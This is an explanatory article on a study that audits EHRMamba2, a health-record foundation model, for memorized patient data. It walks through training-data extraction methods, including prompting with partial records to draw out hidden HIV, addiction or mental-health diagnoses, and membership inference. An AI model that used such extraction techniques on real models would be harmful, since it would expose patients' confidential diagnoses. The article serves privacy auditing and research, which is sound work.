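# The MIT study of patient data leakage from AI models trained on health records

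## The study, the model it tested and the records behind it

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file of a patient's diagnoses, tests, drugs, procedures and notes. Researchers and software companies now train large AI models, called EHR foundation models, on the coded parts of these files, often from hundreds of thousands of patients and sometimes from many millions. These models learn general patterns of illness and treatment, and users can then adapt them to many medical tasks, from forecasting a stroke to estimating which patients will be back in hospital within a month. The records are normally de-identified, which means that names and other listed identifiers are removed before training. However, a model may still retain what happened to a particular patient and reveal it to someone who prompts it in the right way.

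In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) set out six tests for this kind of leak and ran them on one model, EHRMamba2. Sana Tonekaboni is a postdoctoral researcher at the Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard, and the senior author, Marzyeh Ghassemi, runs a research group on machine learning in health at MIT. The other three authors work at MIT, the University of Toronto, Worcester Polytechnic Institute and two Swedish universities. The group posted the paper in October 2025 and presented it that December in the main track of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

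Most people who know of the work learned about it from the MIT News article *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI*, published in January 2026. According to the article, models trained on de-identified records can memorize patient-specific information, the tested model was more likely to leak information when an attacker already knew more about a patient, and people with unique conditions are especially vulnerable. The article also mentions 747 large breaches of health information that the US health department recorded in 24 months. Most were hacking or IT incidents, and the article does not link any of them to a trained model. The paper's results are more mixed than the article suggests. EHRMamba2 revealed no sensitive diagnosis from a patient's age alone, passed several of the tests, and may have made most of its correct guesses by ordinary medical prediction.

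Ghassemi told MIT News that "there is very little risk of harm" if an attacker needs the date and value of a dozen laboratory tests to extract any information, because someone who already has that much of the record has little need for the model.

### How a model learns from coded records

These models do not read a doctor's prose. They read codes, which are standard labels for single medical events such as a diagnosis, a drug or a test result, and they read them in order of time with markers for the gaps in between. One patient's sequence is a trajectory. Here is an invented one, in which HbA1c is a blood test for long-term sugar levels:

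> age 58 · visit begins · type 2 diabetes · HbA1c high · metformin · visit ends · 90 days · visit begins · HbA1c normal · visit ends

Real trajectories look much like this but are longer. *CEHR-XGPT* (Pang, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a Columbia University model in which each gap length under 1,080 days has its own token (the unit a model reads), so a ten-day gap and an eleven-day gap have different tokens. All longer gaps share a single "long-term" token. Laboratory results can take any value, so *EHRMamba* sorts each test's results into five bins and gives each bin a token.

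Training consists of guessing the next code. The model sees the trajectory up to some point, assigns a probability to every code in its vocabulary, and then pays a penalty that depends on how much probability it had put on the code that really came next. Written out, the quantity that training pushes down is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \ln p_\theta(c_{t+1} \mid c_1, \dots, c_t),$$

where the $c$'s are the codes of a trajectory in order and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. Suppose that after "type 2 diabetes, HbA1c high" the model gives metformin a probability of 0.2. The penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the penalty falls to about 0.2.

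That formula already shows the privacy problem, because the model can get from 0.2 to 0.8 in two ways. It can learn from thousands of patients that doctors tend to prescribe metformin for diabetes, or it can store the fact that this 58-year-old, with this exact run of codes, got metformin. Both lower the penalty, and the training objective doesn't favor either. When a common drug follows a common diagnosis, the general pattern is easy to learn, so one would expect the model to learn it. But storing a rare event may be the only way to lower the penalty if nothing earlier in the record predicts it.

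A model trained this way can generate records. A user gives it part of a trajectory as a prompt, and the model draws the next code according to its probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. Because each draw is partly random, two runs from the same prompt will differ, so users generally run the model many times and count how often an outcome appears. If 30 of 100 simulated futures contain a stroke, the model's estimate of the risk is 30%. An auditor can use the same method to count how often a patient's HIV diagnosis appears.

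Other EHR foundation models only turn a trajectory into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the patient's record inside the model. A hospital then trains a small classifier on these embeddings to predict whatever outcome it cares about. The privacy risk is different because anyone can read "alcohol dependence" in a generated record, but someone would have to build a second model to decode an embedding's several hundred numbers. Tonekaboni and colleagues chose EHRMamba2 partly because it produces both records and embeddings, so they could use one model for all six tests.

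### EHRMamba2

Fallahpour, Alinoori and colleagues (2024), in *EHRMamba*, described the first version of the model. They built it at the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, with the Vector Institute's *Odyssey*, an open software library for making EHR foundation models. The name comes from Mamba, a design for processing long sequences. The more familiar transformer compares every item in a sequence with the others, so its cost grows roughly with the square of the length. Mamba instead carries a running summary forward and updates it at each step:

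$$h_t = \bar{A} h_{t-1} + \bar{B} x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the new item, $h_t$ the summary after reading it and $y_t$ the output. Doubling the length of the record therefore only doubles the work. This matters for patients with decades of history, and it let EHRMamba take in 2,048 tokens at a time where an earlier model, CEHR-BERT, took 512.

Fallahpour and colleagues pretrained the model on the records of 93,787 patients, about 22.6 million tokens in total, or some 240 per patient. The dataset is small by current AI standards, and training made 15 passes over it, so the model certainly had the opportunity to memorize records.

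One early measurement suggests that the model did not memorize its training records wholesale. Fallahpour and colleagues cut each trajectory ten tokens before its end and had the model continue it. It got the next token right 38.8% of the time for patients it had trained on and 36.2% of the time for patients it had never seen. Over all ten tokens, the figures were 20.6% and 19.9%. Wholesale memorization would produce a far wider gap. But these figures are averages over many mostly routine codes, so a few dozen memorized patients would barely change them. The measurement also wasn't designed as a privacy test.

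The audited model, EHRMamba2, differs slightly from the one in the 2024 paper, although Tonekaboni and colleagues cite that paper for it. The first version took only procedures, drugs and laboratory tests as input, and it recorded gaps between visits in weeks and months. EHRMamba2 generates diagnosis codes and records gaps down to an hour. The patient and token counts above are for the first version, so they are only a guide to those for EHRMamba2.

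Adibvafa Fallahpour is first author of the model's paper and one of three joint first authors of the audit, so the developers are partly examining their own work. It helps that he knows how the model was built, and the group released its test code so that others can run the same checks. But the study is not an outside inspection, and a developer's choice of thresholds and pass criteria deserves the same scrutiny here as anywhere else.

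### MIMIC-IV, and why the data had to be public

EHRMamba2 was trained on MIMIC-IV, a research dataset from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a hospital in Boston. The dataset covers adults who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2019. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a release with 431,231 hospital stays by 180,733 patients. The later version 3.0 covers about 364,627 people and 546,028 hospitalizations, according to *M3*, a paper on querying the dataset in ordinary language.

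These patients are sicker than the general population. For about a quarter of the hospital stays, the patient died within a year. A model trained on their records therefore learns much more about emergencies than about healthy people's yearly check-ups.

To de-identify the records, Johnson and colleagues removed the 18 kinds of identifier listed in US health privacy rules, including names and locations, and replaced patient numbers with random ones. They also shifted all of each patient's dates by a constant offset, so a stay in 2012 might appear to take place in 2150, but two visits 11 days apart would still be 11 days apart. Researchers need those gaps to study how diseases unfold, but someone who already knows roughly when a neighbour was in hospital, and what for, could use them to recognise the neighbour's record. Tonekaboni made a related point about de-identified data to MIT News: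 "Once you identify them, you know a lot more."

"Public" also needs a qualification. Nobody can simply download MIMIC-IV. Researchers first complete training in human-subjects research and sign a data use agreement.

That access is still enough for an audit, which would hardly have been possible without it. An auditor needs patients' records to check whether a model has reproduced them, and needs to know which patients were in the training data to check whether the model behaves differently on them than on other patients. Most EHR foundation models were trained on private hospital data that outsiders cannot see, so an outsider who extracted a diagnosis from one could not tell whether it was a leaked fact or a plausible invention. Tonekaboni and colleagues give this access as a reason for choosing the model, along with the published details of its architecture, which let other groups retrain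 it.

### How typical the tested model is

Compared with other EHR foundation models, EHRMamba2 is a small, single-hospital model. The Columbia group trained CEHR-XGPT on about 2.6 million patients. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes the Comet models, which Epic, a large American supplier of health-record software, developed with Microsoft and Yale. Their dataset holds 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients, more than a thousand times as many patients as EHRMamba's pretraining set. The largest Comet model has a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Across 78 tasks, including diagnosis, prognosis and hospital operations, the Comet models generally matched or beat models built for a single task, though not on outcomes for patients with high cholesterol.

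Epic has since moved towards using such models. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*, the company is using the same patient database, Cosmos, for a model called Curiosity that forecasts outcomes such as hospital readmission and stroke. TechTarget reported that researchers got access to Curiosity in a virtual laboratory in February 2026. In March Epic (2026) described it as a family of models trained on de-identified records from more than 300 million patients, and said that it contains no identifiable personal information. That assurance concerns names and other identifiers, whereas the six tests address whether a model retains one person's medical history.

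It is unclear whether the difference in size makes Comet more or less likely than EHRMamba2 to leak patient data. A model trained on 118 million patients can rely less on any one of them, but a larger model can also store more specific details. The largest Comet model also trained on 1.7 trillion tokens from a dataset of 151 billion, so it must have gone through the data about eleven times, close to EHRMamba's fifteen. Test results for EHRMamba2 therefore can't establish whether Comet leaks. Outsiders would also have difficulty testing Comet, because Epic makes Cosmos data available only to the health systems that contribute to it.

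### Memorization and generalization

Tonekaboni and colleagues use tuberculosis to illustrate their paper's central distinction. If a 36-year-old has weight loss and a cough, a doctor would want the model to suggest tuberculosis. But if a 36-year-old has only high blood pressure and knee pain, and the model suggests tuberculosis merely because that same patient's training records showed it, the model has disclosed a confidential fact.

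The first case is generalization, in which the model applies what it learned from many patients and could do so equally well for a patient it never saw. The second is memorization, in which the model retains something about a particular patient because that patient was in its training data. Either way, the patient may really have tuberculosis and the model's output is correct, so checking the answer cannot distinguish the two cases.

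The paper's formal definition is looser. A model shows generative memorization if its continuation of a prompt, together with the prompt, forms part of a training record. For embeddings, the condition is that someone can use the embedding to recover information about a training patient. In the example of the invented diabetic, a model that answers "metformin" to the prompt "type 2 diabetes, HbA1c high" meets the first condition through very basic medical knowledge. Read literally, the definition therefore counts a lot of harmless prediction as memorization. Tonekaboni and colleagues are aware of this and built a further test to separate the two. Any figure for what the model "revealed" has to be read with this distinction in mind.

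### Three ways to score a guess

Most of the results are scores for guessing a diagnosis, and three measures recur. Suppose that 50 patients in a group of 1,000 have HIV, and the model flags ten patients, six of whom have it. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here six in ten, or 60%. Recall is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here six in 50, or 12%, so the model misses the other 44. The base rate is the share of all patients who have the condition, here 5%. It is the baseline for judging precision, because flagging patients at random would give a precision of about 5%.

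AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so it needs no cut-off for flagging. Suppose two patients with HIV score 0.40 and 0.10, and three patients without it score 0.30, 0.05 and 0.02. The patient with HIV scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

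A high AUROC does not show that a model has memorized patient records. After further training on specific tasks, the first EHRMamba reached 0.976 at predicting death within about a month of discharge for patients whose records it had never seen. Evidence of memorization would have to go beyond what the model can do for such patients.

### The six tests

Tonekaboni and colleagues designed the tests for a model that outsiders can prompt but not inspect internally. T1 to T4 measure how much patient data the model outputs, and T5 and T6 are used to judge whether that output endangers anyone.

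- T1, trajectory memorization: give the model part of a patient's record and measure how close its continuation comes to what really happened.
- T2, sensitivity: take every code directly related to a sensitive diagnosis, such as HIV or addiction, out of the prompt, and count how often the model generates the diagnosis anyway.
- T3, probing: train a second model to read sensitive diagnoses out of the embeddings.
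- T4, membership inference: try to work out from the model's probabilities whether a given patient's record was in the training data.
- T5, perturbation: change the age or another personal detail in a prompt that drew out a diagnosis, and see whether the diagnosis still appears.
- T6, sub-population: look separately at groups whose members are easy to single out, such as patients with very rare conditions or those over 85.

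## Setting what the attacker knows, and testing whether a record can be rebuilt

Before running any of the six tests, an auditor has to decide how much the attacker already knows about the patient. Almost any competent model will get something right about the rest of a record when the prompt contains most of it, and can only produce a typical patient when the prompt contains none of it, so the interesting cases are in between. A leak means little until the auditor reports how much the attacker had to know to get it.

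### The prompt ladder

Tonekaboni and colleagues use the same set of prompts for most of their tests, varying how much the attacker knows about the patient. In the "random" prompt, the attacker supplies nothing and the model generates a record from scratch. This is mainly a baseline. If a longer prompt brings the model no closer to a patient's real record than the random one does, the attacker has gained nothing from the added information. The "static" prompt supplies personal details such as age or sex, which any neighbour could guess. For EHRMamba2, it contains only age. The longer prompts supply the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the patient's record.

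Ten codes can hold little medical information. The invented diabetic's two visits, shown earlier, take up ten codes, and half of those are markers for visits and gaps. An emergency patient who has a full set of blood tests could use up 50 codes on the first day.

The upper rungs also poorly match what real people know. They contain the start of the record, in order and with nothing missing, while a colleague or cousin is more likely to know scattered, recent facts, such as an operation last spring or the name of a pill. Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest that auditors could also build prompts from a patient's medication history, which would be closer to what such people know, but they report no results for such a prompt.

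The wording of a prompt matters as well as the amount of information in it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2, an early language model, the prompt "3.14159", and it continued with the first 25 digits of pi. When they typed "pi is 3.14159" instead, it got the first 799 digits right, although the two extra words contained none of those digits. An EHR foundation model that reveals nothing after one set of ten codes might therefore reveal something after a different ten. If a leak first appears at 20 codes, the auditor knows that 20 are enough, but a cleverer attacker may need fewer.

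### Does an attacker with a dozen lab results gain anything?

Ghassemi's remark to MIT News about the dozen laboratory tests implies that a leak matters little when the attacker must already know a lot about the patient, because the attack then reveals little new information. Someone who can enter that many dated results probably took them from the patient's file, which usually also contains the diagnoses.

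NYC Health + Hospitals, the city's public hospital system, confirmed a recent breach that affected at least 1.8 million people. According to SC Media's *Data extortion group claims 12 million patient records stolen* (2026), an extortion group then published a preview of what it said were the system's files, and some screenshots appeared to show names alongside HIV records and mental health diagnoses. Anyone who buys files like those can see who has HIV without having to extract it from a model.

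But this argument assumes that an attacker who has part of a patient's record also has the rest, and medical records are scattered across many organisations. *Health data of more than 9.5 million people leaked* (Greig, 2026) reports that Baylor Genetics, a testing company, told US regulators of a breach involving more than 2.8 million people, and that the exposed data included laboratory results. *If you used Quest Diagnostics, your data may have been compromised* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the laboratory company confirmed in October unauthorized access that may have exposed patient records. A thief with a laboratory's files may have years of a person's blood results and still not know that a hospital diagnosed an addiction. A model trained on the hospital's records could reveal that diagnosis.

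Other people hold part of a record without stealing anything. A relative knows the patient's age, main illnesses and rough dates in hospital. An employer knows when someone was off sick, and sometimes why. An insurer has the claims for the years it covered a person, but not necessarily for earlier years. The model's input format helps them a little, because they don't need exact figures. The first EHRMamba used results grouped into ranges, and the time between visits instead of dates. Someone who knew that a result was high, and that it came about three months after the last visit, therefore already had most of the model's input.

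Ghassemi's argument is therefore strong when the attacker has the whole hospital file and weaker when the attacker has only part of it. Most relatives and employers would struggle to produce the first ten codes in order, so for them the static rung, or a prompt made of a few scattered facts, is a more realistic test. The patient must also be in the training data, or the model can only make an educated guess. Almost no one meets that condition for a model trained on one Boston hospital, but far more Americans do for Epic's Comet models, which were trained on the records of 118 million patients.

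### Contextual integrity

The ladder covers what the attacker knows. Whether a disclosure breaches privacy also depends on who receives the information and on what terms. To account for this, Tonekaboni and colleagues use contextual integrity, an idea Nissenbaum (2004) introduced in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain why people object to being watched even in public places. Under this view, a flow of information breaches privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from.

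Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes such a flow by five things: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the condition under which it passes, such as consent or confidentiality. When a family doctor tells a specialist in confidence that a patient has HIV, all five fit the norms of medicine. If the doctor tells the patient's employer the same thing, the flow breaches those norms. The norms protect health as well as patients' feelings, because people who fear that their diagnoses will get out may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which can endanger others as well as themselves.

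Contextual integrity suits medicine because it doesn't treat every disclosure as a harm. For example, a hospital model should be able to suggest tuberculosis to a doctor whose patient has a cough and weight loss. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which Tonekaboni and colleagues cite, used the theory to test whether chatbots' answers about privacy match people's expectations. The medical audit instead uses it to separate useful generalization from harmful memorization.

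Contextual integrity fits memorization less closely than it seems to, because it concerns where information goes rather than where the model got it. Nissenbaum argues that if an analyst infers heart disease from someone's weight and habits, the inferred fact keeps its own norms of confidentiality, even if the analyst obtained the inputs legitimately. The same reasoning applies if an employer enters a job applicant's known history into a model that correctly predicts HIV from general medical patterns. The model has memorized nothing about the applicant, so the six tests would count the prediction as harmless, but the employer has still learned something that no employer should learn this way.

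Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, complain more generally that AI researchers often cite the theory and then simply measure leaks of "sensitive" data. This partly applies to the audit, whose list of sensitive diagnoses fixes the type of information but does not specify the recipient or the terms. The list was also based partly on what privacy law protects, and *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) cautions that laws do not always reflect the norms people live by. In the audit's defence, a model cannot tell who is typing, and Nissenbaum herself accepts that designers may hold some of the five things fixed in a narrow setting. Treating every attacker as an outsider with no right to the record is a reasonable simplification, as long as readers remember that it is the auditors'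 assumption.

### T1: asking the model to continue a real record

The first test, T1, measures how much of a training patient's record the model can rebuild when given the beginning. It is based on the paper's definition of generative memorization, in which the prompt and the model's continuation together form part of a training record. The definition also requires greedy decoding, meaning the model always picks the most probable next code.

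The definition is close to one that *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) gives for text. In the paper's example, the training data contain the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model, given the first four words, produces the number. This points to memorization because nobody could guess the number, but much of a medical record can be guessed.

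In practice, T1 departs from the definition. The auditors do the following:

1. They take 3,000 patients from the training data.
2. They prompt the model from each rung of the ladder: nothing, age, then the first 10, 20 or 50 codes.
3. For every prompt, they draw hundreds of continuations at random according to the model's probabilities.
4. They measure how far the generated codes, 100 at a time, are from what really happened to the patient.
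5. They compare the average distances between rungs, then look at the individual patients with the closest matches.

So T1 replaces greedy decoding with sampling, and exact matching with a measure of closeness. Sampling is the better choice for a privacy test, since a real attacker can sample too. Suppose the model gives a normal blood count a probability of 0.4 as the next code, and alcohol dependence 0.3. Greedy decoding would pick the blood count every time, but the diagnosis would come up in about 30 of 100 samples. Greedy decoding also doesn't reliably find the model's most probable continuation. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives the example of a 50-token passage in which the first token has a probability of 99% and the most probable token at each later step has only 1%. The probability of the whole passage is about $10^{-98}$,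 although greedy decoding would produce it every time.

With hundreds of tries per patient, some sampled continuations will come close by luck, so the auditor has to look at the whole spread of distances and not just the best one. A poor match doesn't rule out memorization either. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that models do not memorize all their training data, and that no single procedure can extract everything they did memorize.

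### Measuring how close two records are

Counting identical codes would be too crude for medicine, in the view of Tonekaboni and colleagues. If a patient received one antibiotic and the model generated a near-equivalent, it came close to the truth. If it generated the right drug a month late, it should lose some credit. They therefore use a version of the earth mover's distance. The name comes from picturing one sequence as piles of earth and the other as holes, and asking for the least work that would fill the holes. With simpler symbols than the paper uses, the formula is

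$$D(a, b) = \min_{T} \sum_{i,\,j} T_{ij}\, \delta(a_i, b_j).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two sequences, $a_i$ is the $i$-th code of the first, and $b_j$ is the $j$-th code of the second. The sum runs over every pair of codes. A separate medical model called MedBERT turns each code into an embedding and places codes with similar clinical meanings near each other. The term $\delta$ is the cosine distance between two codes' embeddings, which is 0 when the embeddings point the same way and about 1 when they are unrelated. "Min" means the smallest total over all allowed choices of $T$.

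The paper uses $T$ for two different things. In the formula, as in the ordinary earth mover's distance, $T_{ij}$ is the plan, which sets how much earth to move from code $i$ to code $j$, and the minimum is over plans. But the text describes $T_{ij}$ as the time difference between the two codes, with a penalty of 1 for every hour. If $T$ were only a time difference, there would be nothing to minimise, and two records whose events all fell within the same hour would have a distance of zero even if they had no code in common.

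A more sensible reading keeps $T$ as the plan and adds the time penalty to the cosine distance. This also fits the stated aim of penalising identical codes that occur at different times. Here is an invented example on that reading. The real patient gets ceftriaxone, an antibiotic, at hour 0 and has a normal potassium result at hour 2. The model generates cefepime, a related antibiotic, at hour 0 and a normal potassium result at hour 3. Let the two antibiotics have a cosine distance of 0.2, and either antibiotic and the potassium result a distance of 0.8. The cost of matching each pair is the cosine distance plus the hours between them:

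| Real record | Cefepime, hour 0 | Potassium normal, hour 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceftriaxone, hour 0 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 | 0.8 + 3 = 3.8 |
| Potassium normal, hour 2 | 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 | 0 + 1 = 1.0 |

Each code has a weight of 0.5. Matching antibiotic with antibiotic and potassium with potassium gives a total of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6. Matching each antibiotic with potassium instead gives 0.5 × 3.8 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 3.3. The earth mover's distance is the smaller total, 0.6.

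Replacing cefepime with an unrelated painkiller, at a cosine distance of 0.7 from the real drug, raises the total by 0.25, to 0.85. The potassium test's one-hour delay already contributes 0.5, so on this reading an hour's delay counts twice as much as giving a painkiller in place of an antibiotic. If the model placed a visit a day late, that error would outweigh almost any clinical difference. Anyone who reuses the measure should therefore set the time penalty carefully.

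### The check on an invented patient

Tonekaboni and colleagues checked the measure on the record of a made-up 76-year-old who enters intensive care with a urinary tract infection and develops sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They added or removed codes at random, swapped drugs for equivalents or for irrelevant ones, and changed laboratory markers of infection from high to low, then measured how far each altered version was from the original. They also compared the original with the records of entirely different patients.

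Substituting equivalent drugs moved the record less than substituting irrelevant ones. Changing laboratory results moved it further, which the group attributes to their number and diagnostic importance, and unrelated patients were further away still. This order supports the measure as a rough guide to clinical similarity. But the check used only one invented patient and no model known to have memorized its data, so it can't show what distance an auditor should expect when a record has leaked.

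Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, ran that missing kind of check on their own rebuilding test. They deliberately trained a model on only 1,000 MIMIC-IV patients until it had memorized them. As they gave it more of a training patient's record, the share of tokens it got right in the target stretch approached 100%. The share stayed low for patients outside the training data. The test counts only exact matches, so a near-equivalent antibiotic is marked wrong, but a result such as "the model rebuilt nearly all of the next 100 tokens" is much easier to interpret than a distance.

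### What T1 found

As the auditors included more of each record in the prompt, the average distance between the sequences EHRMamba2 generated and the real ones fell. This result is the basis for the statement in MIT News that the model is more likely to leak when the attacker knows more.

Better prediction from longer prompts is weak evidence of memorization, because extra context helps any competent forecaster. A later audit of a similar model found that it helped almost as much for patients whose records the model had never seen. T1 used only training patients, so it lacks this comparison. The different prompt lengths may also set different tasks. If the target is the 100 codes that follow the prompt, a 10-code prompt is tested on codes 11 to 110 and a 50-code prompt on codes 51 to 150, which may be easier to predict. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*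 (Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by always testing tokens 401 to 500 and varying only how much of the preceding record the model sees.

The distances also varied widely between patients. An average over 3,000 people could hide a few whose records had leaked almost whole, so Tonekaboni and colleagues examined the closest matches individually. These were short trajectories full of common codes, mostly for routine laboratory tests with normal results, along with time markers. An attacker who extracted one would learn little about the patient.

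That is reassuring about those patients, but ranking by distance favours records like theirs. A long, complicated record is harder to match than a short run of normal results, even if the model has memorized one striking event in it. That patient would rank far down the list, below the records that were examined.

A separate comparison supports the same conclusion as the closest matches. When the model generated records without any patient information, common codes appeared about as often as in the training data, but rare codes appeared less often, so the model will seldom produce an unusual diagnosis this way. The comparison doesn't show what the model might produce when given 50 codes from one patient's record.

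### Why a small distance is not the same as a harmful leak

T1 has no pass mark. Tonekaboni and colleagues say that distances are relative and do not translate easily into risk, and that a closer match is not necessarily more dangerous. Revealing a low white blood cell count does far less damage than revealing HIV, but the formula does not account for damage. In guidance on synthetic patient data, Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal make a similar point about a different harm. They note that similarity between records is not by itself a valid measure of whether someone can identify the patient.

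The distance measure can be a poor guide to harm. In a comparison of 100 codes with 100 codes, each code carries a hundredth of the total weight. Suppose the model gets 99 routine codes exactly right but replaces the patient's HIV diagnosis with an unrelated code at a cosine distance of 0.9. The total distance is 0.009, which looks like an almost perfect reconstruction, even though the HIV diagnosis hasn't leaked. If the model gets that diagnosis right and the other 99 codes badly wrong, the distance is large despite the leak. If the formula is read as additive, a single blood test that arrives an hour late adds 0.01, slightly more than missing the HIV diagnosis.

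## Testing whether a hidden diagnosis comes out

T1's distance measure doesn't reflect harm, so Tonekaboni and colleagues follow it with T2, which checks only for sensitive diagnoses in the records the model generates. T3 then checks for the same diagnoses in the model's embeddings.

### How T2 works

The group chose sensitive diagnoses in three categories:

- **Infectious diseases:** HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis, hepatitis B or C, and chlamydia.
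- **Substance abuse:** addiction to or misuse of alcohol, cannabis, hallucinogens, cocaine and other stimulants, or heroin and other opioids.
- **Mental health:** bipolar disorder and manic episodes, schizophrenia, brief psychotic disorder, paranoia, anorexia nervosa, post-traumatic stress disorder, and personality disorders such as borderline.

They picked these because privacy law protects them strongly and they carry social stigma, and they offer the list as an example for other auditors to adapt. The list omits depression, anxiety and abortion. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026), which audits a model trained on doctors' notes, uses a list of six drawn up with a clinician's help: those three, plus post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder and HIV. A model could therefore pass an audit using one list and fail an audit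 using the other.

The test has five steps:

1. Take a prompt from the ladder: the patient's age, or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the record.
2. Delete every code directly related to the sensitive diagnosis.
3. Have the model continue the prompt many times, as in T1.
4. Flag the patient if more than 30% of the continuations contain the diagnosis.
5. Check the flagged patients against their real records.

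If the auditors draw 300 continuations for one patient and hepatitis C appears in 96 of them, the rate is 32% and they flag the patient. But with 300 draws the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, so a second run could easily give 28% and leave the same patient unflagged.

Tonekaboni and colleagues call the 30% threshold conservative. It is conservative about declaring a leak, but an auditor more worried about missing one would want a lower threshold. A fixed threshold also treats rare and common conditions alike. If a patient's age suggests a 1% chance of HIV and the model estimates 25%, an attacker has learned a great deal, but T2 does not flag the patient.

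### What came out of EHRMamba2

When the prompt contained only the patient's age, the auditors flagged nobody in any category. AUROC was 0.55 for infectious disease, 0.60 for mental health and 0.62 for substance abuse, so age helped a little with the last two.

It would have been surprising if prompts giving only a patient's age had flagged anyone. The reported figures imply that the test covered roughly 29,000 patients, so hundreds must share a typical age, and a prompt that fits hundreds of people can't draw out one person's record. Only 5% to 7% of the patients had a diagnosis in any one category. The model would have had to put the risk at some age above 30% to cross the threshold on age alone. The result shows that a neighbour who knows only a patient's age gets nothing useful from this model, but it is weak evidence about whether the model memorized patient records.

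The longer prompts gave these results. The last column is not in the paper and is worked out below.

| Category | Prompt | AUROC | Precision | Recall | "Positive prediction count" | Patients flagged (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 10 codes | 0.672 | 0.353 | 0.004 | 6 | 17 |
| | 20 codes | 0.697 | 0.444 | 0.006 | 8 | 18 |
| | 50 codes | 0.742 | 0.411 | 0.018 | 23 | 56 |
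| Substance abuse | 10 codes | 0.706 | 0.467 | 0.023 | 49 | 105 |
| | 20 codes | 0.719 | 0.594 | 0.024 | 41 | 69 |
| | 50 codes | 0.751 | 0.577 | 0.084 | 162 | 281 |
| Mental health | 10 codes | 0.669 | 0.889 | 0.004 | 8 | 9 |
| | 20 codes | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.007 | 11 | 15 |
| | 50 codes | 0.724 | 0.721 | 0.114 | 202 | 280 |

The "positive prediction count" column almost certainly counts only correct predictions, though its heading suggests all the patients flagged. For mental health at 50 codes, the count is 202 and the precision is 0.721. If the auditors had flagged 202 patients in total, 145 correct flags would give a precision of 0.718 and 146 would give 0.723. If 202 is the number of correct flags, 202 out of 280 gives 0.721. The same reading fits all nine rows. At ten codes, for example, the count is 8 and the precision is 0.889, which is 8 out of 9 and can't be produced by any whole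 number out of 8.

The auditors flagged about 280 patients, of whom 202 had a mental health diagnosis and 78 did not. A recall of 0.114 means that those 202 were 11.4% of all patients with such a diagnosis, so there were about 1,770 in total. The model therefore missed nearly 1,570 of them, even when given 50 codes from each record.

More context usually led to more correct flags, but for substance abuse the number fell from 49 at 10 codes to 41 at 20 because the auditors flagged fewer patients, though a larger share of those flags were correct. The big increase came at 50 codes, where the three categories together had 387 correct flags out of 617.

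### Why a precision of 72% is not a leak rate

The model's flags for mental health were right 72% of the time, 12 times the base rate of about 6%. Its flags for infectious disease and substance abuse did nearly nine times better than chance.

A model that had memorized nobody would also beat chance, because the rest of a medical record contains clues to the hidden diagnosis. If a patient's first 50 codes include lithium and regular blood tests for lithium levels, a doctor could probably infer bipolar disorder even with its code deleted, and so could a model that has seen many such patients. Fallahpour and colleagues reported that, after further training, the first EHRMamba predicted high blood pressure, fluid disorders and disorders of fat metabolism with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.93, using only procedures, drugs and laboratory tests. Those conditions are common and the model could use much longer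 records, so its scores aren't directly comparable with T2's, but they make T2's 0.72 to 0.75 look unremarkable.

Ronaghi and colleagues later tightened the procedure. When a prompt included a patient's medication list, they removed the drugs associated with the target diagnosis as well as the diagnosis itself. They also ran every prompt on patients outside the training data, matched to the training patients by age, sex and number of notes. T2's main weakness is that it has no such comparison group.

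Stibbe and colleagues audited a similar model trained on MIMIC-IV. They tested for depression, which about 12% of the patients had, using 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients with the diagnosis. Each prompt was the shortest opening stretch of the patient's record that no other training record shared, and it contained no depression code. They generated 20 continuations per patient, each up to 1,000 tokens long.

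Among patients with depression, the diagnosis appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for training patients and 16.8% for held-out patients. For patients without the diagnosis, it appeared in 11% to 12%. The opening of the record therefore weakly predicted depression, and did so just as well for patients whose records the model had never seen, as would be expected if the model was inferring the diagnosis from general patterns.

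The result has limits, some of which Stibbe and colleagues point out. Their prompts were deliberately short, and in about a third of the patients with depression the diagnosis first appeared after the thousandth token, too late for many continuations to reach. An average over 300 people could also hide a single leak. If the model had memorized one patient and produced the diagnosis in all 20 continuations instead of the usual three or so, the overall rate would have risen by less than 0.3 percentage points, too little to notice. In their position paper on synthetic records, Stibbe and colleagues make the general point that a near-random average shows only that an attack performs poorly on average.

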